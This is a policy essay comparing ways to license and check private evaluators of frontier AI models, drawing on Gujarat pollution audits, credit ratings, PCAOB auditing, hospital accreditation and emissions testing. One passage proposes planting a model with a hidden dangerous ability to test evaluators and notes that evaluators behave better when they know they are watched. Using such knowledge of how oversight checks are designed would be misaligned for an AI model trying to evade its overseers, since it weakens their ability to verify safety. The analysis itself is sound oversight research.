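Insurance may also leave developers more freedom. In 2025 comments on the draft report of a California policy working group on frontier AI, LawAI argues that liability rises automatically with the risk and lets developers, who often know the cheapest ways to reduce it, choose their own precautions. In a LawAI blog post, an employee of an AI insurer adds that insurers sometimes have a reason to prevent harm that their customers lack. For example, fireproofing a house also protects the neighbours, and a company that insures the whole street gets more of that benefit than the homeowner does.

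But an insurer cares only about losses it has to pay for. According to Noema, developers are generally liable only if they neglected a well-established precaution that the victim can prove would have prevented the harm. A new kind of disaster might not meet that test. If a policy pays at most $5 billion, the insurer also has no financial reason to care whether a disaster would do $5 billion or $500 billion of damage.

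Several proposals address larger losses. Trout (2024) would make developers above a computing threshold join a government insurance programme and pay a fee for each training run. Trout recommends basing the fee on computing power, but if that were the only factor, careful and careless developers would pay the same for the same amount of computing. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a defined disaster happens. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) discusses making AI firms share liability for each other's disasters, which might lead them to set up a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done. Each firm would then have a financial reason to watch its competitors, but one large claim might bankrupt a mutual with so few members.

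Insurers may not want to cover AI developers. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. If a law required coverage, developers might find no insurer willing to sell it, or only the most optimistic one. An insurer that underestimates a rare risk can collect premiums for many years before it pays a claim, and the managers who set the price may have left by then.

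The more basic problem is that an insurer needs reliable information about the risk. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the think tank CSIS, describes how little insurers can see of their customers' AI use. They often can't tell which models a customer runs or whether its claimed safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify such claims. Insurers also have no trusted outside assessment of catastrophic risk from frontier AI, according to a Fortune (2026) article that supports the FRONTIER Act.

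Insurance probably won't replace evaluators, but it could change who hires them. An insurer with billions at stake would want an accurate report and could refuse to cover a developer that denied access. The public might learn little, since an insurer can set a premium without publishing the evidence behind it.

### Why the same verdict persuades some people and not others

The models so far concern the accuracy of an evaluator's findings. Whether people accept those findings depends on what they think the evaluator would do, which may be quite different from what it does.

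Suppose two groups each think a model has a 20% chance of being unsafe, and both believe that safe models always pass. The first group thinks the evaluator passes 10% of unsafe models. The second suspects that the evaluator is too close to the developer, and thinks it passes 70% of them. Imagine 1,000 such models, of which 200 are unsafe. The first group expects 20 unsafe models and 800 safe ones to pass, so after a pass it should think there is a 20/820, or 2.4%, chance that the model is unsafe. The second group expects 140 unsafe models and 800 safe ones to pass, so it should think the chance is 140/940, or 14.9%.

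Both groups reason correctly from the same report but still disagree by a factor of six. A failing verdict would make both certain that the model is unsafe, because neither believes a safe model can fail.

Another evaluator in this example has a reputation for hostility to AI companies. People think it passes only 2% of unsafe models but fails half of the safe ones.

| How people see the evaluator | Belief that the model is unsafe after a pass | After a fail |
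|---|---|---|
| Strict and fair | 2.4% | 100% |
| Friendly to developers | 14.9% | 100% |
| Hostile to developers | 1.0% | 33% |

A pass from the hostile evaluator is the most reassuring result in the table, but a fail from it is much weaker evidence than a fail from the friendly one. The political scientist Randall Calvert showed in 1985 that a rational decision maker can have good reason to consult a biased adviser. This is because, according to *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998), an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can be a warning that a neutral adviser couldn't give. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) describes people as highly alert to the motives of those who inform them.

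However, a surprising pass is informative only if the hostile evaluator's verdicts depend on the facts about the model. If people thought it passed models more or less at random, they would learn almost nothing from a pass.

A failing verdict can make people more confident that a model is safe. This could happen if they think a politically controlled evaluator punishes companies that defy the administration, and that those companies tend to be the careful ones. If they expect the evaluator to fail 40% of safe models but only 20% of unsafe ones, a failing verdict should lower their estimate of the probability that the model is unsafe from 20% to 11%. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) uses a rational model to study a similar pattern in elections, where negative information about a candidate sometimes strengthens a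 voter's good opinion of them.

*Learning and Signalling* (1997) models policymakers who consult experts partly to learn and partly to convince other people. A developer with both aims might do well to hire one of its critics, because the risk of a harsh report would make a favourable one convincing. Hiring a friendly evaluator as well would not always help. In *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025), a leader sometimes does better to drop a loyal but less informed adviser, because this keeps the better-informed and more biased one truthful.

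These calculations assume that people start with the same belief and revise it consistently. Some people may instead reject evidence that doesn't suit them. The calculations don't show how many people do this or which group is right about the evaluator. If a licence persuaded the suspicious group that the evaluator passed 40% of unsafe models rather than 70%, a pass would lower their belief that a model is unsafe to 9% instead of 15%. If the evaluator still passed 70% of unsafe models, the licence would have made that group's beliefs less accurate.

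## What experiments on auditors and inspectors found

Gujarat, a state in western India, had licensed private auditors for more than a decade when economists began an experiment there in 2009. The auditors measured pollution at factories, and many of their readings were false.

### Licensed auditors whom nobody checked

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories likely to pollute heavily to get a yearly environmental audit, because government inspections seemed to be failing. On paper, some of the rules were stricter than those in the July FRONTIER text. The Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator, had to recertify each audit team every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 factories a year, and a firm could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row. The board could also decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But each factory chose and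 paid its own auditor, and the auditors' work got very little oversight.

Auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, and the average price was about $480. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) estimates that a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of factory in the sample, cost about $800. Many auditors probably weren't taking all the readings they reported. The board thought the reports were useless for enforcement and hardly reviewed them. Factory owners sued unsuccessfully to end the audits, arguing that the board never followed them up.

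The researchers and the board tried a different arrangement on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For a randomly chosen half of them, they changed four things:

- the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a modest profit;
- staff from engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks, repeating a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks;
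- in the second year, auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate earned $700.

The other factories continued to choose and pay their auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of these factories, without warning the auditors that this could happen.

### How much the auditors' reports improved

The results are clearest for soot and dust from boiler chimneys. Where factories chose their own auditors, the auditors reported 93% of readings as within the legal limit and 73% as just within it (75% to 100% of the limit). The colleges found 59% over the limit and only 19% just within it.

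Across all pollutants, these auditors reported 29 percentage points more readings as legal than the colleges did. Under the new arrangement, the gap fell by roughly 80%, to about 5 points. Auditors still understated pollution, but by nearly 70% less on average.

Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the legal limit at a factory the researchers had assigned to it than at one that had hired it. The new arrangement therefore didn't work just by attracting more honest firms.

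About six months after the last audits, average pollution readings were also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories with assigned auditors than in the comparison group. J-PAL, the research centre to which the experiment's authors belong, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

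That pattern fits the way the board punished factories. When it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities over 70% of the time. For factories less than 50% over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. The factories that cleaned up were the dirtiest ones, which faced the greatest risk of punishment if an auditor reported honestly.

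### What the experiment says about licensing

The experiment tested the effect of changing who assigns, pays and checks licensed auditors. It did not compare them with unlicensed auditors, because every auditor in it had the board's certificate. The results at the ordinary factories still show that licensed auditors can file false reports on a large scale when the licensor doesn't check them.

Duflo and colleagues also tested the four changes together, because the sample was too small to test each one separately. They have some evidence on two of them. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. At the ordinary factories, auditors reported more accurately if one of their clients had recently had a back-check. The researchers didn't randomise either comparison, so both are weaker evidence than the main result.

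The parts probably depend on each other. For example, an assigned auditor can still take a bribe if nobody checks the work. Congress might adopt only the cheapest part for AI evaluators and expect the full 80% improvement.

| | Ordinary audits in Gujarat | Reformed audits in Gujarat | July FRONTIER text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who licenses the auditor or evaluator? | The state regulator | The state regulator | The Under Secretary |
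| Who picks it? | The factory | A random draw | The developer |
| Who pays it? | The factory | A central fund | Most likely the developer |
| Who sets the fee? | The factory and the auditor | The researchers, in advance | The developer and the evaluator, unless regulations say otherwise |
| Who does back-checks? | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, on 20% of readings | A second evaluator, if the Under Secretary asks for one |
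| Does accuracy affect pay? | No | Yes, in the second year | No |

The FRONTIER text is closer to the arrangement that failed. An AI evaluator would work under much more public attention than a small audit firm in Surat, which might make it more careful. Still, the Under Secretary could adopt several of the reforms through regulation, and they don't have to be expensive. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reforms in Gujarat cost $1,300 per factory, including the factories' spending on pollution control, and brought benefits of $7,300, although those figures depend on strong assumptions about the harm pollution does.

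Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software so that neither auditors nor officials choose who audits whom. 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, reports that the new guidelines also require someone to double-check the auditors' work. J-PAL does not report any measurements of the auditors' accuracy since then. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the people double-checking audits might eventually collude with the auditors.

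India has since combined a national licence with random assignment. The Environment Audit Rules, which the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued in August, require auditors to register, but leave the setting of their fees to later guidelines. If a registered auditor and a government official submit conflicting reports, the official's report is final, which makes the audits more accurate only if the official is right more often than the auditor.

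### What extra government inspections achieved

At the same time, the team ran a second experiment in Gujarat on the government's own inspections. They doubled the inspection rate at some factories and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). These factories complied only slightly more often than before.

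The extra visits seem to have been poorly targeted, since they turned up fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator targeted itself. When the regulator chose where to go, it visited half of the factories less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest as often as ten times a year. In simulations based on the experiment, visits the regulator targeted reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. The regulator still had poor information about which factories were polluting, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

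Assigning auditors to factories at random helped because factories could no longer pick a friendly one. Randomly choosing which factories to inspect didn't help much, because it made no use of what the regulator already knew about them.

A government evaluator could easily visit all of the roughly five frontier developers, so it would mostly use its discretion to choose which models, logs and employees to examine. The Gujarat results support letting it follow its suspicions. But the simulations assume a regulator that wants to reduce pollution as much as possible. An official could misuse the same freedom to punish a company for annoying the president. One compromise would be to let evaluators choose most of what they examine and select the rest at random.

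Neither experiment replaced private auditors with government inspectors, so they don't show which of the two would be more accurate.

### Experts who believe their own biased reports

The honesty condition in the previous section applies to an auditor who knowingly invents a pollution reading. But an expert can also favor a client without noticing.

Court cases are a poor place to study whether experts favour the side that hires them, because lawyers look for experts who already agree with them. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, the psychologist Daniel Murrie got around this problem by deceiving the experts. For the 2013 paper *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders' files, leading some to believe they were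 working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

The experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to rate the offenders as more dangerous. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations, which means that about 80% of the prosecution's experts would give a higher score than the average expert for the defence if the scores follow a bell curve. Other differences were smaller, and the paper attributes the effect to "some" of the experts. The experts used well-researched scoring systems, so a standard test doesn't necessarily prevent this kind of bias. Even after the researchers sent them their scores, the experts didn't see themselves as biased, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*.

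These experts also leaned towards the prosecution, which in a criminal case is the government, when they thought they were working for it. Bias towards a client can therefore affect government work too, although people often discuss it as a problem of private money. Government AI evaluators could likewise lean towards whatever their agency hopes to find, whether that is a dangerous model or a safe one.

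Accountants show a weaker version of the effect. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm five cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half were told to imagine that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second group 21%. The statistical evidence for this difference is modest, and the two groups' own valuations did not differ significantly. But a real client might have more influence than these imaginary ones, and the consent form's title, "Auditor independence and bias", put the participants on their guard.

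Moore and colleagues then ran two experiments with people who weren't professional auditors. In one, participants advised either the buyer or the seller of a company and then privately estimated its value. They could earn an extra $3 if their private estimate came close to that of a panel of accounting and finance professors. In both experiments, people who had acted as advocates remained biased when they tried to judge impartially. Their public and private judgements were consistent, which suggests they believed what they had told their clients.

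Larger penalties may do little to correct an evaluator that believes a mistaken report, although they could make it work more carefully. It should help more if the developer is no longer the evaluator's client and if people who have never worked for either do the back-checks.

### From 473 factories to five developers

An auditor in Gujarat spent about three days a year at each factory, and more auditors volunteered for the experiment than the researchers needed. AI evaluators are scarcer, and one may need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year at a time when learning about a client takes a lot of work. A licensor could randomly assign an AI evaluator to a developer for, say, three years. If only two qualified evaluators were available, the draw would be fairly predictable, but the developer still wouldn't control it.

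Duflo and colleagues also think auditors have more reason to protect their reputations in a market with few firms. But they say recent American experience suggests this isn't enough without regulatory oversight.

Paying auditors for accuracy would be harder to copy. The researchers could rank auditors because they had many readings to compare, but back-checking 20% of the reports on five developers would mean checking about two a year, far too few to rank anyone. The licensor would do better to repeat part of every evaluation.

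A back-checker in Gujarat could also return to the same chimney ten days later and measure the same pollutant in the same way. Nobody can measure a model's ability to help build a biological weapon so directly. Two honest teams may get different results because one is better at drawing out what the model can do, or because the developer has changed the model between tests. Back-checks would at least require developers to keep the tested version available for the second team.

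The licensor could also test evaluators by planting problems. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman to secretly change something and see whether the monitor reports it. For AI, the licensor could build a test model with a hidden dangerous ability and count how many evaluators found it. This would show whether evaluators are competent as well as honest, and give the licensor a known answer on which to base their pay. The planted model would have to look like an ordinary one, or evaluators would try harder on that test.

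More accurate reports might also affect an AI company's behavior less than they affected the factories in Gujarat. About a tenth of those factories had their utilities cut off at least once in the year before the experiment, so owners knew the board would act. Under the July FRONTIER text, a developer could usually ignore its evaluator's recommendations.

Congress would have one advantage over the board in Gujarat, because with only five developers, the licensor would notice a missing report immediately. In the experiment, around 30% of the factories submitted no audit report in a given year, even though the board could close them for it. Some said the rule didn't apply to them, and the researchers suspect that especially dirty factories were among those that didn't report.

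## How licensed private evaluators have performed in other industries

In the United States, government-approved private evaluators rate bonds, audit company accounts, inspect hospitals and test car exhausts. In all four cases, the party being evaluated normally chooses and pays the evaluator, as AI developers would under the July FRONTIER text. The licensors differ much more in how they check the evaluators' work.

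| Evaluator | What government approval does | Who picks and pays | Who checks the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-rating agency | Before the 2008 crisis, many financial rules relied on approved agencies' ratings | The company or bank that issues the bond | The SEC, which may not regulate the ratings themselves |
| Company auditor | Only registered firms may audit public companies | The company | A public board, which re-examines a sample of audits |
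| Hospital accreditor | A hospital that passes counts as meeting Medicare's safety rules | The hospital | State inspectors, who repeated a sample of inspections until 2020 |
| Emissions garage | Only licensed garages may issue the certificate a driver needs | The driver | State officials, through open and undercover audits |

### Credit-rating agencies

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The SEC began recognising certain rating agencies in 1975, and for decades federal rules used their ratings to determine, for example, which debts a money-market fund could buy. A 2006 law replaced this recognition with formal registration but barred the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. Many investors therefore had to use ratings whose quality the SEC could not control.

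The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crash, found that Moody's gave its top rating, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. The commission blamed poor computer models as well as pressure from the banks that paid for the ratings. Former employees also testified that managers cared more about revenue and market share after Moody's went public. Because several causes were at work, it isn't possible to tell from the crash how much of the error came from having banks pay for the ratings.

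A change in the 1970s provides a cleaner test. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, while its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) went on charging investors until July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose to match Moody's. A general improvement in companies' finances can't explain this, because it would have raised Moody's ratings too. S&P raised its ratings only on bonds where it had a greater conflict of interest, either because the bonds were likely to bring in higher fees or because their issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

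Jiang and colleagues estimate that the average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved the issuer roughly $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. That bias is far too small to explain triple-A ratings on bad mortgages. The study compares the agencies' ratings with each other rather than with later defaults, so S&P's earlier ratings may have been too harsh. But if the switch had only made S&P more accurate, it is hard to see why only the bonds with the most at stake would have received higher ratings.

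Rating agencies paid by investors also face a conflict of interest, since an investor who already owns a bond may not want it downgraded. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants' ratings leaned towards what their investor clients would prefer. They leaned less when the rated company had more sophisticated investors who might scrutinise the rating.

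In May 2010, during debate on the Dodd-Frank financial reforms, the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken of Minnesota that would have stopped issuers from choosing who gave the first rating to their structured securities, which are built from pools of loans. A board supervised by the SEC would have assigned the rating agency instead. The issuer would still have paid for that rating and could have bought more from any agency.

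House and Senate negotiators replaced the plan with a study, but the final law told the SEC to adopt Franken's system unless it found a better one. SEC staff published the study in December 2012, and the commission held a public discussion the following May but has never adopted the system. Opponents said agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to do it well, and investors would mistake an assigned rating for a government endorsement. They also doubted that a board could measure accuracy well enough to decide which agencies deserved more business.

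The Gujarat experiment weakens the first objection, although its assigned auditors also faced back-checks. The concern about endorsement is harder to dismiss, because investors had already relied too heavily on credit ratings that federal rules only mentioned. However, Dodd-Frank told regulators to remove such references from their rules and required the SEC to examine every registered rating agency once a year.

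Rating agencies' mistakes can eventually be counted, which gives them an advantage over AI evaluators. An agency rates thousands of bonds, and after some years anyone can see how many of its triple-A borrowers defaulted. AI catastrophes are too rare to give evaluators a similar record.

### Company auditors and the board that inspects them

Audit firms must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) before they can audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. Congress created the board in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Before that, audit firms reviewed one another every three years, and the profession paid for the reviews. Companies still hire and pay their own auditors, but the board now checks the auditors' work afterwards, funded mostly by a charge on all listed companies.

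The board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least every three years. Inspectors review selected audits and test the firm's system of quality control. If they think an auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion, they raise the problem with the firm. Unless the firm has a satisfactory answer, the problem goes into a public report, which doesn't name the client. The firm must then do the missing work and change how it does later audits. Criticisms of its quality control stay secret if it fixes the problems within 12 months, which gives it a reason to act quickly but prevents the public from learning about the problems it fixed in time.

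*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) tested whether investors trusted company accounts more once these inspections began. It looked at how far share prices moved when companies announced profits above or below analysts' expectations. If investors trust the figures more, prices should move further.

In *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, an earlier version of the paper, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2019) found that an earnings surprise of 1% moved the share price by 3.7% before the new system and by about 4.4% afterwards, an increase of nearly a fifth. Their comparison group was foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the board wasn't yet inspecting. Those companies faced the same American markets and most of the same new laws, so neither the markets nor those laws are likely to explain the difference.

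The timing also fits, since the effect was weak after the first limited inspections in 2003 and became stronger after the full ones in 2004. Gipper and colleagues also found it among clients of small American audit firms, which the board inspected for the first time in different years. The effect was no larger among former clients of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, where a natural recovery from the scandal should have been strongest.

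This is unusually good evidence that public oversight can make private evaluators more credible. However, it doesn't separate the effect of inspections from the effect of the board's new standards and penalties. It also compares public oversight with peer review, rather than licensed auditors with unlicensed ones. Two of the three researchers had ties to the board, Gipper as a research fellow and Leuz as an economic adviser.

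Share prices measure investors' trust in companies' accounts rather than the accuracy of those accounts. Investors could have been wrong to trust the accounts more, although Gipper and colleagues cite separate research in which inspections improved audits of companies' internal controls. Investors also lose money if they misjudge an auditor, and many follow auditing professionally. A voter who hears that an AI model has passed an evaluation has much less reason to find out how good the evaluator is.

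The board is in a weaker position in 2026. Last year the House passed a measure to abolish it, but the Senate removed the measure. Since then the SEC has replaced all but one of the board's members, cut its budget and made it shrink its staff, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). The Supreme Court's 2010 ruling on the board allowed the SEC to dismiss members without showing cause. In July 2026 the law firm King & Spalding told audit firms that there had "never been a better time" to challenge the inspectors' findings successfully.

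In August the board published remarkably good results for the four largest firms, known as the Big Four:

| Year of inspection | Inspected Big Four audits with serious deficiencies | Ernst & Young alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 26% | 37% |
| 2024 | 20% | 28% |
| 2025 | 8% | 5% |

With about 64 audits inspected at each firm, the overall drop in 2025 is very unlikely to be due to luck. The CLS Blue Sky Blog article puts the odds of that at one in 14,000. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been between 14% and 17%.

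The auditors may really have improved that much. But the board released a staff study of the improvement alongside the 2024 results, and it released no such study this time. The four reports were also dated over a span of nine weeks, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. The article suggests that some firms persuaded the new board, or less probably the SEC, to remove findings that the staff had proposed. It labels this speculation, and outsiders can't check it because the law keeps the drafts secret. An investor reading the 8% figure therefore can't tell whether the audits improved or the inspections became more lenient.

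### Hospital accreditors

A hospital that wants payment from Medicare, the federal health programme for older Americans, must meet federal safety conditions. It can have a state agency inspect it or hire a private accreditor approved by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the programme. In 2021, about 82% of participating hospitals used a private accreditor, and most of those used the non-profit Joint Commission.

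CMS used to check accreditors' work by having state inspectors repeat the whole inspection at a sample of hospitals. The inspectors went within 60 days of the accreditor's visit, without knowing what the accreditor had found, and CMS then compared the two sets of results. The figures below come from *Medicare* (2004), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), and from CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress* (2025).

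| Accreditor and fiscal year | Hospitals inspected again | Hospitals where the state found serious deficiencies | Of those, hospitals where the accreditor missed some or all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission, 2000–2002 | 500 | 157 | 123 (78%) |
| Joint Commission, 2019 | 88 | 43 | 37 (86%) |
| All accreditors, 2019 | 99 | 48 | 42 (88%) |
| All accreditors, 2020, until March | 40 | 19 | 18 (95%) |

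These figures make the accreditors look somewhat worse than they are. CMS treats an accreditor that finds two of three serious problems the same as one that finds none. Some problems may have arisen between the visits, although CMS tries to allow for that. Many of the problems concern the building, such as its fire safety, rather than medical care. The Joint Commission also complained to GAO that the comparison left out problems it had found and the hospital had fixed before the state arrived.

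But GAO also counted deficiencies individually, which avoids the all-or-nothing rule, and found that the Joint Commission had still missed 69% of them. The Joint Commission and the states agreed about most of what they checked because hospitals met 98% of the requirements. That agreement is weak evidence that the Joint Commission's inspections worked, since the main purpose of an inspection is to find the other 2%.

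CMS reports a more flattering figure for 2019, 42% instead of 88%, because it divides the number of hospitals with missed problems by all the hospitals it inspected again, including those with no serious problems. GAO warned in 2004 that this measure could hide poor performance. Suppose inspectors revisit 200 hospitals, find serious problems at 40, and learn that the accreditor missed them at 32. The official rate is 16%. If hospitals improve so that only 20 have serious problems and the accreditor misses them at 16, the official rate falls to 8%, although the accreditor still misses problems at 80% of the hospitals that have them.

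GAO also found that CMS had little power over the Joint Commission, whose approval Congress had written into law. CMS couldn't even put it on probation. Congress ended that status in 2008, but the Joint Commission's results in 2019 were no better than before. A finding against an accreditor still affected the hospital most immediately. The hospital lost its accredited standing with Medicare and came under state supervision until it fixed the problem, while the accreditor kept its other clients.

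For years CMS also scored accreditors on how promptly they sent letters and whether their database entries were correct, among other things, and accreditors usually scored above 90%. In 2020 CMS recognised that these measures were administrative and did not assess how well accreditors inspected hospitals.

The pandemic stopped the repeat inspections in March 2020, and CMS describes those of 2019 and 2020 as the last of the traditional kind. In fiscal 2024, CMS resumed a method it had piloted earlier, in which government observers accompany the accreditor's inspectors and score their work. Observers can see poor technique that a second inspection would miss, but the inspectors know they are being watched and may perform much better than usual. CMS has proposed a rule that combines observation with repeat inspections, and the National Center for Health Research, an advocacy group, supports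 using both.

Small samples also make accreditors hard to compare. The accreditor DNV advertised that it had by far the lowest rate of missed problems in fiscal 2018. Two years later its official rate was 67%, the highest CMS reported for any hospital accreditor, but that was based on nine hospitals. Neither figure is strong evidence of whether DNV is better than its competitors.

Missed deficiencies matter most when they harm patients. In 2018 Lam and colleagues compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies had inspected, using the records of more than four million Medicare patients. *Patient Outcomes No Better For Joint Commission–Accredited Hospitals Than Peers* (Commins 2018) reports that patients at accredited hospitals were no less likely to die within 30 days, and only slightly less likely to return to hospital after treatment for common medical conditions. Joint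 Commission hospitals did no better than those with other accreditors. Ashish Jha, who co-wrote the study, told reporters that the result was worrying because large, wealthy hospitals are more likely to have Joint Commission accreditation (Advisory Board 2018). People would expect such hospitals to do better anyway.

This is one of the few large comparisons between approved private evaluators and government ones, and it doesn't clearly favour either. It can't show which inspectors were more accurate. If state inspectors do find more problems, that apparently didn't save enough lives to show up in the figures.

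Other researchers are more positive about accreditation. Pellegrini (2019), replying to Lam and colleagues, counted 170 studies with a statistical analysis, 135 of which favoured accreditation or certification. But counting studies gives weak ones as much influence as strong ones, and well-run hospitals may be more likely to seek accreditation. A narrower review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, found 24 studies of patient outcomes. Fifteen reported a benefit, five found none, and no study found harm overall. Some of the 24 studies compared hospitals that closely followed the accreditor's standards with hospitals that didn't, which tests the standards more than the inspectors.

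The choice of hospital accreditor seems to matter little. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes*, a 2026 study, compared hospitals accredited by DNV and by the Joint Commission on 24 measures and found a significant difference on one, about as many as would be expected by chance.

AI regulators would have no equivalent of these mortality figures. Thousands of hospitals treat similar patients every day, so researchers can eventually learn whether an inspection regime does any good, even when the inspections are poor.

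### Emissions garages

Many states require cars to pass a regular emissions test, and most of those states leave the testing to licensed private garages. In California, these garages failed too few cars, even though drivers will usually pay a garage to repair a car it fails.

*An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market* (Hubbard, 1998) compared individual tests by private inspectors there with roadside tests by state officials, who stopped about 2,500 randomly chosen cars a year, with no consequences for the drivers. After allowing for differences between the cars, Hubbard concluded that private inspectors' actions cut the failure rate from about 40% to about 20%. Inspectors could, for example, warm up an engine to improve its readings or be lenient in the visual check.

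Some drivers may have tuned their cars before a planned test, but tune-ups alone can't easily explain the gap. There was no gap for newer cars tested at dealerships, where a warranty covered repairs and drivers had less need of a lenient inspector.

*How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2001) found that garages had a financial motive to pass cars. Drivers were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it, and failing one more car a month eventually cost a garage about $98 a month in inspection revenue. An earlier working paper, *Consumer Beliefs and Buyer and Seller Behavior in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, estimated that an independent garage would lose 5.6 inspections a month if it failed one more car a month. Chain stores such as Sears were stricter, as were garages with more inspectors. Hubbard's explanation is that an individual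 inspector in a large business gains less from keeping a particular customer happy.

Licensed garages in New York were more likely to pass a car when they had more competitors nearby. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 of these garages between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so garages couldn't compete by charging less. Each additional garage within about two city blocks raised the chance of passing by 0.07 to 0.12 percentage points, depending on the statistical controls. Only 7% of cars failed, so even the low estimate means that one more competitor led garages to pass about one in every hundred cars that should have failed.

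That is a small effect, and Bennett and colleagues inferred cheating from pass rates without observing it. They had several ways to rule out innocent explanations:

- Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of the New York City Police Department, did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby. They had no customers to lose.
- Competition raised pass rates more for older cars, whose tests were easier to fake. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes just before the test, and the rules let older cars pass with more of the resulting blanks.
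- Garages in their first year of business, which most needed customers, responded to competition with more leniency than established ones.

Garages faced some risk of losing their licences. State officials carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits in 2010, but revoked only 66 licences and suspended 109. The average garage did roughly 600 tests a year, so a lenient one could pass many dirty cars before it had much chance of losing its licence.

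A garage owner can cheat on an emissions test in private, with the customer's approval, and nobody will ever trace a particular child's asthma to a particular car. AI evaluators would face closer public attention, but they would depend far more on each client than a garage does on each customer.

### What separates the better cases from the worse

Company auditing has the best record of the four, even though the company still chooses and pays its auditor. Its licensor inspected individual audits every year, published how many were deficient, and made audit firms correct their methods. The other licensors each lacked part of this. The SEC had no power over the quality of ratings. New York officials visited garages but seldom revoked a licence. CMS repeated whole inspections and published the results for decades, but the consequences fell mainly on hospitals rather than their evaluators. The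 CMS experience suggests that rechecking evaluators' work achieves little unless they have something to lose from a bad result.

Evaluators' performance also depends on who uses their findings. Investors want to know whether a company's accounts are false, and they can sue the auditor if they lose money. A driver wants a certificate and doesn't care whether the test was accurate. Bond investors had good reason to care about the accuracy of ratings before 2008, but some bought any bond with the rating their rules required, and courts often treated ratings as opinions protected by the First Amendment. It is hard to say how much of the auditors' better record comes from the board and how much from the threat of lawsuits.

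The ranking also depends on what researchers measured. They judged hospital accreditors and garages by the problems they missed, but the main evidence for auditing is that investors trusted the accounts more. Auditors look less impressive when judged by the work they missed. In 2023, inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26% of the Big Four audits they examined. Inspectors choose many of those audits because they look risky, and a deficiency means that the auditor lacked evidence, not that the accounts were wrong. Even with those caveats, 26% is a high rate after twenty years of inspections.

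## How government inspectors and industry bodies have performed in other industries

A federal inspector doesn't lose a client by reporting bad news, and an industry body doesn't have to compete for customers. Both can still get things wrong, because they may not understand what they see or may rely on the company's own engineers to explain it. Their superiors may also want the industry to prosper. The records of three federal agencies and two industry bodies show how much these problems matter.

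| Body | Who pays for it | Who does the checking | What the public can see |
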